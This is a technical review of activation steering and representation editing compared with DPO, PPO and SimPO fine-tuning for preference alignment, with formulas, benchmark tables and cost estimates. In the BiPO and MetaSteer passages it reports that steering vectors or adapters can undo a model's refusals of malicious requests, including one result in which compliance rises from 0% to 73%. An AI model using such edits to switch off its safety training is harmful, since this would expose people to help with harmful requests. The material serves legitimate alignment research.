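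RAHF's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval is about twice its standard error, but on MT-Bench, DPO scores higher than the RAHF variant that did best on AlpacaEval. The human evaluation is more persuasive. People preferred RAHF-SCIT's answer to DPO's in 41% of comparisons, preferred DPO's in 21% and called 38% ties, a net win of 20 points for RAHF-SCIT. They preferred RAHF-Dual's answer in 35% of comparisons and DPO's in 22%, with 43% ties. Six volunteers judged 100 dialogues each, which is consistent with 100 dialogues for each of the paper's six comparisons. If so, chance alone would produce a gap as large as RAHF-SCIT's less than 2% of the time, and one as large as RAHF-Dual's about 11% of the time.

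This is some of the best support for premise 4, because the judges were people. But the comparison wasn't quite even. Liu and colleagues split UltraFeedback into parts and trained DPO on the first, whereas for RAHF they used the first part to teach the model and a second to train the adapter.

The result also depends heavily on the edit's strength, $\alpha$. RAHF-SCIT's win rate on AlpacaEval was 70.3% with $\alpha = 1$ and 67.5% with $\alpha = 10$, both below plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers. But the average on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning was slightly higher at $\alpha = 10$ than at $\alpha = 5$ (57.7 against 57.3). Most of these tests are multiple-choice, and their average did not reflect the 20-point drop in win rate when GPT-4 judged the written answers. A small loss on such tests is therefore weak evidence for premise 5.

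Liu and colleagues tested whether the first step was necessary by comparing RAHF with LORRA, an earlier method from Zou and colleagues. LORRA trains the same kind of adapter but relies on what the model already associates with a good or bad assistant. It scored 4.41 on MT-Bench, more than a point below either form of RAHF. A version that used only the preferred answers scored 5.22. Scores on AlpacaEval also fell without the first step. These results count against a strong reading of premise 1. The model had some representation of a good assistant before it was trained on the UltraFeedback pairs, but that representation was a much poorer guide than the one it learned from them.

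### Is the PPO baseline credible?

PPO's 44.7% is 29 points below plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which is suspicious. The paper's discussion of earlier work states that methods without a reward model, such as DPO, lag behind reinforcement learning, and it cites these experiments as proof, but the experiments show the opposite.

Some of the gap probably comes from the set-up. DPO's reference model had already been fine-tuned on the preferred UltraFeedback answers. PPO started from the HH-RLHF model instead, so it had to learn the UltraFeedback style from the reward alone, with a low learning rate ($5\times10^{-7}$) and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Length may also have mattered, since these win rates are not corrected for it. In a published example, when a user asks for an executive summary of a company, the PPO model writes one paragraph and the DPO model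 writes six headed sections.

The PPO model matched plain fine-tuning on MT-Bench, so it wasn't broken. However, people preferred RAHF-SCIT's answers in 88% of comparisons and PPO's in 1%. The 44.7% is therefore believable for this run, but it is weak evidence about PPO in general, because PPO greatly improved a base model of the same size in the RLCD experiments. The comparison with DPO is more reliable.

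### Steering vectors trained on preference pairs

A developer can keep the edit simple by training only a vector. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, were dissatisfied with CAA, which averages hidden states at the letter of a multiple-choice answer. One of CAA's questions is about someone who has found buried gold and could keep it without telling the authorities. Cao and colleagues appended the letter of the greedy option to this question, added CAA's wealth-seeking vector and let Llama 2 7B Chat continue. The model still advised against keeping the gold, so the hidden state at that letter was evidently a poor guide to what the model would write next.

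Their method, BiPO (bi-directional preference optimisation), works with whole answers. Let $\pi(y \mid x; v)$ be the probability of answer $y$ when the program adds $v$ to the hidden states at one layer. BiPO minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(d\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x; dv)}{\pi(y_c \mid x)} - d\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x; dv)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $d$ is 1 or −1 at random. With $d = 1$ this is the DPO loss, except that the vector is the only thing in training and the unedited model serves as the frozen copy. Training starts from $v = 0$. For each batch, the program draws $d$, sends the gradient back through the later layers and updates $v$.

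The random sign $d$ makes the vector work in both directions. Suppose adding $v$ doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. The difference between the two logarithms is $2\log 2$, about 1.39. If subtracting $v$ does the reverse, the difference is −1.39, and multiplying by $d = -1$ gives 1.39, so both cases have the same low loss. A vector that helped when added but did nothing when subtracted would have a higher loss. Training also determines which end of the direction is better, so BiPO avoids AlignEZ's sign problem.

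The clearest results are on refusal. Llama 2 7B Chat complied with none of a set of malicious requests, and adding a CAA vector didn't change that. Adding a BiPO vector raised compliance to 73%. When the requests ended in a string of characters optimised to defeat the model's safety training, the model complied with 16% without a vector. Subtracting the BiPO vector reduced this to zero, while subtracting the CAA vector left it at 16%. Vectors for four other behaviours, including power-seeking, changed MMLU accuracy by at most half a point on 1,710 questions.

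All these behaviours are narrow, but the loss doesn't require them to be. A developer could train a BiPO vector on unmodified general preference pairs.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspect that BiPO's loss ties the edited model too closely to the original one. If the aim is to bring the Golden Gate Bridge into answers about programming, the desired answer is one that the original model would almost never write. Their loss, RePS (reference-free preference steering), drops the ratios. For a steered answer $y_s$ and an ordinary answer $y$, it trains the edit to increase

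$$\frac{w}{|y_s|}\log \pi(y_s \mid x; v) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x; v).$$

Dividing by the number of tokens, $|y_s|$ or $|y|$, keeps long answers from counting more. The weight $w$ is the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities in the unedited model, with a minimum of 1. If the ordinary answer has a log-probability of −50 and the steered one −80, $w$ is 30, so training concentrates on making the unlikely answer likely. A second part of the loss teaches the opposite behaviour. For this part, the program removes any positive component of the hidden state along the vector instead of subtracting the vector. AlignEZ's ReLU edit removes components in the same way.

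Wu and colleagues tested RePS on AxBench concepts in four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using 72 pairs per concept. It beat both BiPO and ordinary next-token training on the steered answers, but prompting still worked better. When used to suppress a concept, RePS resisted jailbreak prompts that bypassed a written instruction.

The case for dropping the original model is weaker for general preferences. People mostly want answers the model could already have given, not an assistant that brings up a bridge in every answer, so staying close to the original model is an advantage.

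Wu and colleagues also cite evidence that BiPO vectors become less effective in large models, but a trained vector can still work in a large model. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained one that makes Llama 3.1 70B more or less relationship-seeking, meaning more or less inclined to joke, express emotion and claim experiences of its own. In a check with 297 people, this behaviour increased linearly with the vector's strength, and the text stayed coherent.

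Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to the steered models every weekday for four weeks. Ratings peaked at moderate strengths and were lower for the warmest model. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones at the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Helpfulness ratings barely differed. The vector gave precise control over a quality that people wanted only in moderation and partly tired of. Preference pairs collected in single sessions would have overstated the value of that quality, which would have been as much a problem for fine-tuning as for steering.

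### Sparse vectors and low-rank edits

A single coordinate of a hidden state usually takes part in many unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then turns the list back into a hidden state. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, train a vector in this longer list. With $E$ for the encoder and $D$ for the decoder, the edited state is

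$$D\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E(h) + v)\big) + \big(h - D(E(h))\big).$$

The second bracket restores whatever the autoencoder lost, so the edit does nothing when $v$ is zero. The ReLU makes the edit depend on context. If $v$ lowers a feature by 2, a value of 3 falls to 1, but a value of 0 stays at 0.

YaPO uses BiPO's loss, which divides by the unedited model's probabilities, although Bounhar and colleagues call YaPO reference-free. Their printed formula lacks the minus sign, which is surely a misprint, because minimising it as written would favour the worse answers.

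YaPO trained much faster than BiPO on Gemma-2-2B. Its loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. The gains in behaviour were more mixed. The main test asked about everyday customs in different countries that share a language, first as multiple-choice questions and then as open questions, which a language model marked out of 10. These are the averages over prompts that name the country and prompts that don't:

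| Method | Portuguese, choice | Arabic, choice | Portuguese, open | Arabic, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.1% | 19.3% | 5.49 | 3.00 |
| CAA | 41.0% | 20.0% | 2.60 | 2.10 |
| BiPO | 28.9% | 22.5% | 5.87 | 3.10 |
| YaPO | 41.7% | 25.0% | 5.62 | 3.27 |

BiPO produced the better open-ended answers in Portuguese, despite its higher training loss. CAA raised multiple-choice accuracy in Portuguese by 17 points but halved the score for written answers, so the multiple-choice test alone would have suggested that it worked. On four other behaviours, such as hallucination and power-seeking, CAA averaged 1.90 without training, against 1.76 for YaPO and 1.68 for BiPO, although CAA was very sensitive to steering strength.

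Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) goes one step further and trains a small map on the hidden states. In its strongest variant, LoReFT, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + R\,(Ah + c - R^{\top}h).$$

The columns of $R$ are a few perpendicular unit vectors. $R^{\top}h$ gives the current components of $h$ along them, and $Ah + c$ gives the target components for this context. The edit replaces the current components with the targets and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. If a single direction represents detail and its target for some prompt is 2, a component of 0.5 rises by 1.5, a component of 2 stays the same, and a component of 3 falls by 1. ReFT edits hidden states only at the prompt's tokens, and attention carries the effect into the answer.

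Wu and colleagues also trained LoReFT, with four directions in each of four layers, and LoRA. RePS beat the other two losses for both, as it had for vectors.

### The claim that DPO is a steering vector

A trained vector can be seen as a small piece of fine-tuning, and fine-tuning might itself amount to little more than a vector. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that this is true of DPO. If they are right, editing could replace much of DPO, which would support premise 3.

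Their argument starts with answers that are one token long. Let $a$ be the better token, $b$ the worse one and $h$ the last token's final hidden state. The difference between their log-probabilities is again $h\cdot(u_a - u_b)$, because the sum over the vocabulary cancels, and the frozen copy contributes only a constant $k$. The DPO loss for this pair is therefore $-\log\sigma(\beta M)$, with the margin $M = h\cdot(u_a-u_b) - k$, and its gradient is

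$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,(u_a - u_b).$$

Lowering the loss means moving $h$ along $u_a - u_b$, the difference between two columns of the unembedding matrix. The prompt affects how far $h$ should move but not in which direction. Wolf and colleagues prove a related result for a simpler preference loss, for which one step of gradient descent is the same as steering with a strength equal to the learning rate.

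Both results treat the hidden state as the thing that training changes. Training actually changes weights, and that makes a difference. Suppose the last layer computes $h = Wz$ from an input $z$. A step of size $\eta$ on a training prompt with input $z_1$ then changes the final hidden state of another prompt, with input $z'$, by

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,(z_1\cdot z')\,(u_a - u_b).$$

The change is large for similar prompts and small for unrelated ones. In the burglar and baker example, the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). DPO trains the model to prefer "Sorry" to "Sure" for the burglar and "Sure" to "Sorry" for the baker. The two directions are exact opposites, so their average is zero and no single fixed vector can produce both preferences. Weights can learn the distinction, even in this simplest case. After one step on each pair, a new prompt with input (0.9, 0.1) moves 0.8 units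 towards "Sorry", and one with input (0.2, 0.8) moves 0.6 units towards "Sure".

To test whether DPO does this in practice, Raina and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two sets of conversations. For each of many held-out prompts, they subtracted the original model's final hidden state from the trained model's. They then averaged these shifts to get a vector $v^\star$. Most individual shifts had a cosine between 0.92 and 0.96 with the average. When they applied SVD to all the shifts, the second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first.

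Moving the original model's states along the direction $v^\star$ made its answers better aligned and less toxic, up to a moderate strength. Beyond that, the answers drifted from what the user had asked. Subtracting $v^\star$ from the trained model's states gradually undid the training, and at full strength the model behaved almost like the original.

The cosines are stronger evidence than the singular values. In the example of the burglar and the baker, all the shifts lie on one line, so the second singular value would be zero, even though the prompts move in opposite directions. Cosines above 0.9 rule out such opposing shifts, because they require nearly all the shifts to point the same way.

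But a cosine of 0.96 leaves 8% of a shift's squared length outside the common direction, and a cosine of 0.92 leaves 15%. Because the second singular value is small, that remainder must be spread over at least eight other directions. The remainder may well matter most, since a fixed shift at the last layer can't make a model refuse the burglar's request while still helping the baker.

A shared shift also needn't represent a preference. Raina and colleagues measured one position per prompt, and training on any set of polite, well-formatted answers might shift the states there similarly. Repeating the measurement after DPO on randomly labelled pairs would show how much of $v^\star$ depends on which answers people chose. Raina and colleagues also equate $v^\star$ with $u_a - u_b$, although an answer of many tokens doesn't correspond to a single column in the unembedding matrix.

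Raina and colleagues' measurements don't establish their conclusion that DPO teaches models how to behave, not what to believe. The final hidden state might shift along one direction because earlier layers have learned to judge the request differently. *Alignment may be localized*, a blog post about a causal study of preference training, traces the effect in one model to a few circuits in the middle layers, whereas Raina and colleagues find the dominant direction most clearly in layers 22 to 30. Both findings can be right, since every later hidden state includes what the middle layers added.

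### The reply from MetaSteer

Jafari and colleagues accept the formula for one token but point out in *MetaSteer* that it gives no common direction when the tokens vary.

Longer answers raise another difficulty. The formula is exact only at the position where the two answers first diverge. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, with different hidden states, so the sums over the vocabulary no longer cancel. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient of the DPO loss for each token's score. Multiplying by the unembedding columns turns it into a gradient for the hidden state $h_t$ at position $t$ of the better answer:

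$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_t} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\Big(u_{y_t} - \sum_v \pi(v)\,u_v\Big),$$

where $M$ is now the margin for the whole answer and $y_t$ is the token at that position. Training pushes $h_t$ away from the average of the tokens that the model expected and towards the token that the answer contains. If the model was already certain of that token, there is no push at all. The worse answer gives the same expression with the opposite sign. At the point of divergence the two averages are equal, so they cancel and leave $u_a - u_b$. Everywhere else, each position has a direction of its own, and an answer of 200 tokens can contribute up to 200 of them.

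So the algebra doesn't show that DPO acts as one vector, but it doesn't rule that out either. Many different pushes could still add up to a similar shift for most prompts, as the cosines suggest.

In MetaSteer, Jafari and colleagues add LoRA matrices to the query, key, value and output projections of every attention block and train them with the DPO loss on pairs pooled from many concepts. They call this steering, but the procedure is DPO with LoRA. The adapter's effect varies with the text because how strongly one token attends to another depends on the adapted vectors of both.

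MetaSteer uses one adapter per model, which also works for concepts that weren't in the training data. In all six models tested, it beat the best reference method on AxBench and on CLaS-Bench, which tests how well a method makes a model answer in a given language. On personality traits, it did about equally well as the best reference method. In the two Gemma models, however, its AxBench scores for following the user's instruction were 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 2 lower than those for prompting. MetaSteer could also weaken refusals of harmful requests.

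Jafari and colleagues then compared MetaSteer's average shift with the CAA vector for each of 150 concepts. The two agreed most for broad changes, such as switching language or output format. They agreed less for concepts like the framing of an argument, where the right change depends on the preceding text. General preference involves both kinds of change, so a vector might capture tone and layout fairly well but do worse with the substance of an answer. The comparison is only suggestive, because some other fixed direction might work even where agreement with CAA is low.

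BiPO could test the claim about DPO more directly, because the two methods share a loss and differ mainly in what they train. If DPO does little more than add a vector, a BiPO vector trained on the same general preference pairs should produce answers that people like about as much as DPO's.

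## Results, data and computing cost compared with fine-tuning

Editing is attractive mainly because it should take less computation than fine-tuning, so a comparison has to cover both results and computation. A fair comparison gives both methods the same preference pairs and trains the fine-tuned model properly, because a short run or a low learning rate makes editing look better than it is. It also includes a plain prompt asking for better answers, since prompting needs neither training nor access to hidden states. Developers should choose edit strengths and learning rates on prompts outside the test, and shouldn't judge the results with a reward model or a loss that either method optimised. RE-Control, for example, beat DPO on reward, but its lead disappeared under other judges. RAHF's lead over DPO held up with human judges, but the two methods had trained on different data.

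### PaLRS: a vector from 100 pairs

La Cava and Tagarelli make one of the boldest claims for editing. They report that a single vector from 100 preference pairs matches or beats DPO trained on up to 10,000. Their method, PaLRS (preference alignment via residual steering), works as follows:

1. Draw 100 pairs at random from a dataset about one kind of task, either mathematics or coding.
2. Run each answer through the model without its question. Record the hidden states at the chat template's closing tokens, in layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the network.
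3. For each token position and layer, subtract the mean state of the rejected answers from the mean state $\mu^+$ of the chosen ones. This gives a set of candidate vectors $r$.
4. Pick the candidate with the largest dot product with $\mu^+$, and scale it to the length of $\mu^+$.
5. While the model writes, add $\alpha$ times this vector to the hidden state of every token at that one layer.

After the scaling, $\alpha$ is roughly the edit's length divided by the hidden state's length, so edit strengths are comparable between models. The fourth step is odd because the part of a vector that points along $\mu^+$ mostly makes the hidden state longer, and the next block's rescaling largely undoes that.

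La Cava and Tagarelli compared PaLRS with DPO and with SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which needs no frozen copy of the model. SimPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the better answer should win. They trained both on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs and reported the best result. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In the table below, the fine-tuned scores are calculated from the percentage leads in the paper, and all figures are percentages of problems solved.

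| Model | Maths: unedited | Maths: PaLRS | Maths: fine-tuned | Code: unedited | Code: PaLRS | Code: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 34 | 41 | 41 | 38 | 48 | 43 |
| Llama 3B | 62 | 70 | 62 | 60 | 67 | 61 |
| Llama 8B | 72 | 82 | 75 | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 | 53 | 41 | 15 | 23 | 18 |
| OLMo 7B | 75 | 77 | 75 | 52 | 60 | 55 |

PaLRS gained an average of 7 points on each test. It was also much faster. For Llama 8B in mathematics, finding the vector took about 25 seconds, while DPO took 2,444 seconds.

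However, PaLRS beat only a weak version of DPO. Fine-tuning barely changed most of these models, probably because there was so little of it. Based on the published batch sizes, DPO updated the weights about 10 times with 100 pairs, 16 times with 1,000 and 39 times with 10,000. The learning rate peaked below one millionth and was still rising for about half of each run.

The PaLRS scores are also the best of many settings. La Cava and Tagarelli searched over the strength, the layer, the token position and the random seed, which determines the 100 pairs. They apparently compared the settings on the benchmarks themselves, each reduced to about 100 problems. If an edit has no real effect but randomly changes the outcome on 16 of 100 problems, its measured gain has a standard error of 4 points. The best of five such edits would seem to gain 4.7 points on average, and the best of 25 almost 8, slightly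 more than PaLRS did. The PaLRS gains may still be real, but the test should be repeated with settings chosen on other problems.

The best strengths ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Every model performed worse at 1.0 than at its best strength, and Mistral and Llama 1B began to decline at strengths as low as 0.4 to 0.6. On five tests of other abilities, the average relative change was about 1% or less for four of the five models. Llama 3B lost 3.2% with the mathematics vector, which also lowered its coding score from 60% to 56%.

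La Cava and Tagarelli chose mathematics and coding because the answers are either right or wrong, which avoids using a judge that favours long answers. But correctness is only one part of what people want, and a correct final answer can come from bad reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a dentist drills 4 of James's 30 teeth and caps 7 more teeth than he drills, so he fixes 15 in total. The steered model subtracts the 4 drilled and 11 capped teeth from 30 and says the dentist fixed the remaining 15, which are actually the teeth he left alone. Its answer of 50% still counts as correct because the two groups are the same size.

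### Combining an edit with fine-tuning

A developer can combine the two methods. Adila and colleagues trained the base model Mistral 7B with DPO on parts of UltraFeedback, then applied AlignEZ to the trained models. GPT-4 compared the answers with the base model's. DPO on 1% of the data followed by AlignEZ achieved about the same net win as DPO alone on 25%.

UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, so the edit made up for about 14,700 missing pairs. Human judgements for that many pairs would cost about $14,700 at a dollar each, while language-model labels, which UltraFeedback uses, would cost less than $150.

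The result is good evidence that editing helps when data are scarce, but weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general, because 25% was easy to beat. Adila and colleagues trained for only one pass and started from the base model, whereas the usual method first trains the model to follow instructions. They say small DPO runs aligned the model poorly, even as the number of preference pairs grew.

We also can't infer how much the edit would improve a model trained on all the data from the fact that it matches DPO trained on 25% of it. The gains from the edit and from full training would overlap if AlignEZ mainly makes a base model behave like an assistant, because full training already does that. They would add up if AlignEZ corrects something that DPO misses. Testing this requires applying the edit to a well-trained model and measuring the change.

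Editing hidden states can also help during training. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) added steering vectors to the hidden states while models learned from worked answers in mathematics, coding and question answering. This improved 11 of 12 results across three Qwen models. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 59.1% to 62.9%. With the same default settings, a variant that computes a vector for each example raised Llama 3.2 3B's average score by only 0.23 points. The paper attributes this small gain to the choice of layer.

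### A fixed vector on general preference data

PaLRS used a separate vector for each kind of task. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tried a single vector on UltraFeedback, whose prompts cover many topics. They computed the vector as the mean difference from 1,000 pairs in Gemma-2-2B-it and measured the SimPO loss on held-out pairs. They also trained an adapter that selects which features of a sparse autoencoder to strengthen or weaken for each token.

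The loss was 6.99 for the unedited model and 5.64 with the mean difference at its best strength. A version of the mean difference computed from the autoencoder's features reached 5.39, the adapter 2.58 and full fine-tuning with SimPO 2.19. The mean difference therefore closed 28% of the gap in loss between the unedited and the fully fine-tuned model.

Even that probably overstates the effect of the mean difference. At a strength of 0.1 the loss was already 5.69, and making the vector twenty times as strong lowered it by only another 0.05. Extrapolating the autoencoder version's losses to zero strength also gives about 5.7. The unedited model would therefore probably have scored about 5.7 in this set-up, not 6.99, which means the mean difference had almost no effect. This is some of the most direct evidence against using one fixed direction for general preference, though it comes from one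 layer of one small model.

The adapter achieved a low loss, but the edited model gave poor answers. When asked for actors who started on Broadway, it wrote a list with almost no spaces between the words. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53.5% to 7.1%, and the 9-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 75.7% to zero. The adapter had learned to lower the loss mainly through formatting. In the smaller model, switching off the style features raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off features for concepts such as honesty and safety raised it only to 2.63.

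By comparison, AlignEZ, which makes much weaker edits, had a small effect in Adila and colleagues' factuality test. The share of the model's claims supported by a reference source fell from 45.8% to 45.2% for Mistral 7B and from 44.4% to 43.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Fine-tuning damaged the smaller model's mathematics just as much, leaving it with a score of 4.4%. Ferrao and colleagues had fine-tuned that model themselves. For the larger one, they used a version published by SimPO's developers, which scored 77.8%, slightly above the original model. The baseline's settings can evidently determine whether fine-tuning appears to destroy or preserve an ability.

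### Benchmarks for single concepts

The broadest comparisons of editing, prompting and fine-tuning test one concept at a time. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each method could make two Gemma models bring 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the request and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. For each concept, the study used half of the prompts to choose the edit strength and the other half to test it.

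On AxBench, prompting scored 0.89 on average, LoRA 0.62 and the mean difference 0.24. Full fine-tuning scored 0.68, but was tested only on the smaller model and 20 concepts. LoReFT came second to prompting at 0.74. Wu, Arora and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, but it edits hidden states, so AxBench is evidence only against simple edits. Its fine-tuning baselines also learned only from answers that contained the concept, with no preference training.

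Later work narrowed the gap. RePS, by Wu and colleagues, came closer to matching prompting, and MetaSteer did better than prompting. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that vectors from sparse autoencoders, which had scored only 0.17, come close to LoRA if developers use labelled data to select the features. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains edits to imitate the changes that a prompt makes to the hidden states. However, the size of a method's lead depends on how much damage the benchmark allows. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) counted only answers above a minimum rating for relevance and fluency. Raising that minimum from 1.0 to 1.5 narrowed the gap between methods from 186 to 46 percentage points but didn't change their order. Yang, Jiang and colleagues counted more kinds of damage in SteerScope and found that no edit was clearly better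 than prompting.

A concept like a bridge is far from general preference. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark called SteerEval, which varies how specific the target is. At the broadest level, the model should for instance express autonomy. At the middle level it should do so in a certain way, by presenting decisions as self-made, and at the narrowest it must use the word "self-authored". A separate validation set determined the edit strength. These are the harmonic means for Gemma-2-9B, out of 4, averaged over personality, sentiment and language:

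| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Mean difference | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Prompting works better overall, as Xu, Xu and colleagues conclude, but nearly all of the mean difference's shortfall comes from instructions that require exact wording. On broad aims, the mean difference matched the prompt in Gemma and came within 0.2 points of it in Qwen and Llama, although a prompt with three examples did better in those two models. "Be more helpful" is more like a broad aim than an instruction to use a particular word, so AxBench and the overall SteerEval score may understate how well editing would work for general preferences.

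In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025), a mean difference vector was better than DPO at making Llama 3.1 8B express emotions such as joy and anger. The target emotion appeared in 87% of open-ended answers with a prompt that included examples, 75% with the vector in two middle layers, 74% with fine-tuning on emotional text and 58% with DPO. The text was slightly less fluent with the vector than with either kind of fine-tuning. The vector, the fine-tuned model and the DPO model were made from different datasets, so the data may explain part of the difference.

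The comparisons differ in what they test and in how well they meet the conditions for fairness:

| Comparison | What it tests | Fine-tuning baseline | Prompting baseline | Choice of edit strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLRS | correct answers | DPO, SimPO | no | apparently on the test |
| AlignEZ with DPO | general preference | DPO | no | none needed |
| *The Anatomy of Alignment* | general preference | SimPO | no | on the test pairs |
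| AxBench | single concepts | full, LoRA | yes | on separate prompts |
| SteerEval | single traits | none | yes | on separate prompts |
| *Psychological Steering in LLMs* | emotions | full text, DPO (both with LoRA) | yes | best runs reported |

None of these comparisons covers general preferences and includes both a well-trained fine-tuning baseline and a prompting baseline. Prompting did best in most of the tests that included it, so leaving it out of the tests of general preference is a serious gap.

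### What each method costs

Labels are often the largest cost. If each human judgement costs a dollar, 10,000 cost $10,000 and 100 cost $100. PaLRS saves far less on computing. The DPO run took 2,444 seconds on eight GPUs, or 5.4 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5 at a dollar per GPU-hour. Editing therefore saves a lot of money when it needs fewer human labels, but much less when a language model supplies the labels.

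The 25 seconds for PaLRS also leave out the search for good settings. Suppose the machine generates 2,000 tokens per second across many requests. Testing 25 settings on 100 problems, with 300 tokens per answer, would take 375 seconds, fifteen times as long as finding the vector. Fine-tuning needs a search too, and each of its trials includes a training run.

Most edits add little computation per token. A fixed vector takes 4,096 additions. AlignEZ takes about 8,000 multiplications for each direction in each edited layer, so 100 directions in five layers take 4 million, less than 0.1% of the computation in a 7-billion-parameter model. But RE-Control's gradient steps added about 40% to the generation time. A prompt takes up room in the context, but a server can process it once and reuse the result.

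Editing takes much less storage than fine-tuning when every user needs a different model. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes up 8 kilobytes at the usual precision, while a full copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes. For 10,000 users, that is 82 megabytes against 140 terabytes. LoRA adapters are in between, at perhaps 17 megabytes each. This advantage applies to personal preferences but not to general ones, which are the same for everyone. For those, a developer needs only one fine-tuned model, and running it takes no more computation than running the original.

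Access to the model can matter more than how much data or computing a method needs. Editing requires control over the hidden states during generation, which customers of a closed model normally don't have. They can still write a prompt, and some providers let them fine-tune.

### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

AlignEZ can need much more computing than a fixed vector, because the model writes two traits and two contrasting answers for every query before it responds. Fine-tuning has a one-off cost $F$ and adds nothing per query. If $g$ is the cost of generating one pair, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

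$$Q^* = \frac{F}{g}$$

queries.

Suppose that the eight-GPU machine rents for $8 an hour and again generates 2,000 tokens per second. With 30 tokens per trait and 300 per answer, a pair takes 660 tokens, or 0.33 seconds, and costs 0.073 cents. For DPO on 10,000 pairs, assume one run of 2,444 seconds:

| Source of the 10,000 training pairs | One-off cost | Queries until fine-tuning is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
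| Already available | $5.43 | 7,400 |
| Written by the model itself | $12.76 | 17,400 |
| Labelled by a language model, 1 cent each | $105 | 144,000 |
| Labelled by people, $1 each | $10,005 | 13.6 million |

The second row is the closest comparison, because neither method uses outside labels and RLCD has shown that fine-tuning on self-generated pairs can work. A service with a million queries a day would pass that point in about 25 minutes and the last row's in two weeks. Ten trial runs instead of one would add about $49, which matters in the first two rows but very little in the last.

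A more immediate problem is that the user would wait almost seven seconds before the real answer began. At 50 tokens per second for each user, the model would take 0.6 seconds to write the traits and another 6 to write the contrasting answers, even if it wrote both answers at once.

Both problems disappear if the developer generates pairs for a sample of queries and reuses the resulting alignment subspace for other queries. Pairs for 100 queries cost 7 cents, and after that AlignEZ costs almost nothing. The edit would then have to work on queries that weren't used to build the subspace. This test is harder and more useful, since a deployed assistant mostly receives queries its developers have never seen.

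### Use in deployed models

These experiments provide little evidence about commercial use. The tests of PaLRS, AlignEZ, AxBench and SteerEval all used open models with at most 12 billion parameters, and La Cava and Tagarelli leave very large models to future work. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues used a larger model and came closer to everyday use, but it was an experiment on relationship-seeking behaviour, not a product aligned to general preferences.

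Public information may not answer the question either. A company could store a fixed vector in its model's biases before release, as the formula by Xu and colleagues allows, and customers could not tell its effects from those of training.

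## How preference edits fail

An edit with a good average score can still make a deployed model worse. Apart from the loss of general ability, four failures matter most, and fine-tuning shares all of them to some degree. An edit is unreliable if it improves some answers and worsens others. It damages safety if it makes the model comply with harmful requests more often or behave badly on unrelated subjects. Its traits are entangled if the direction for one quality, such as helpfulness, also changes another, such as length. A measurement is misleading if it shows a gain that people wouldn't notice or misses harm that they would.

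### Opposite effects on different prompts

Early steering studies mostly reported averages. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual prompts. They computed CAA vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they added the vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the target answer's score minus the other answer's score. The slope of this difference against strength is the question's steerability. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, meaning that the vector made the target answer less likely.

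Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the target answer was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No", but in many datasets the vector still worked much better for one option than for the other. Balancing keeps the answer label out of the vector, but it can't make the model respond to the vector equally for both options. The same datasets also tended to be steerable in both models, so the variation seems to depend more on the behaviour or the data than on the model.

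The vectors usually still worked with new system prompts and user instructions, but their effects were weaker. They carried over best when the unedited model behaved similarly with the original and new prompts. This is inconvenient for developers, who most need an edit where the model doesn't yet behave as they want.

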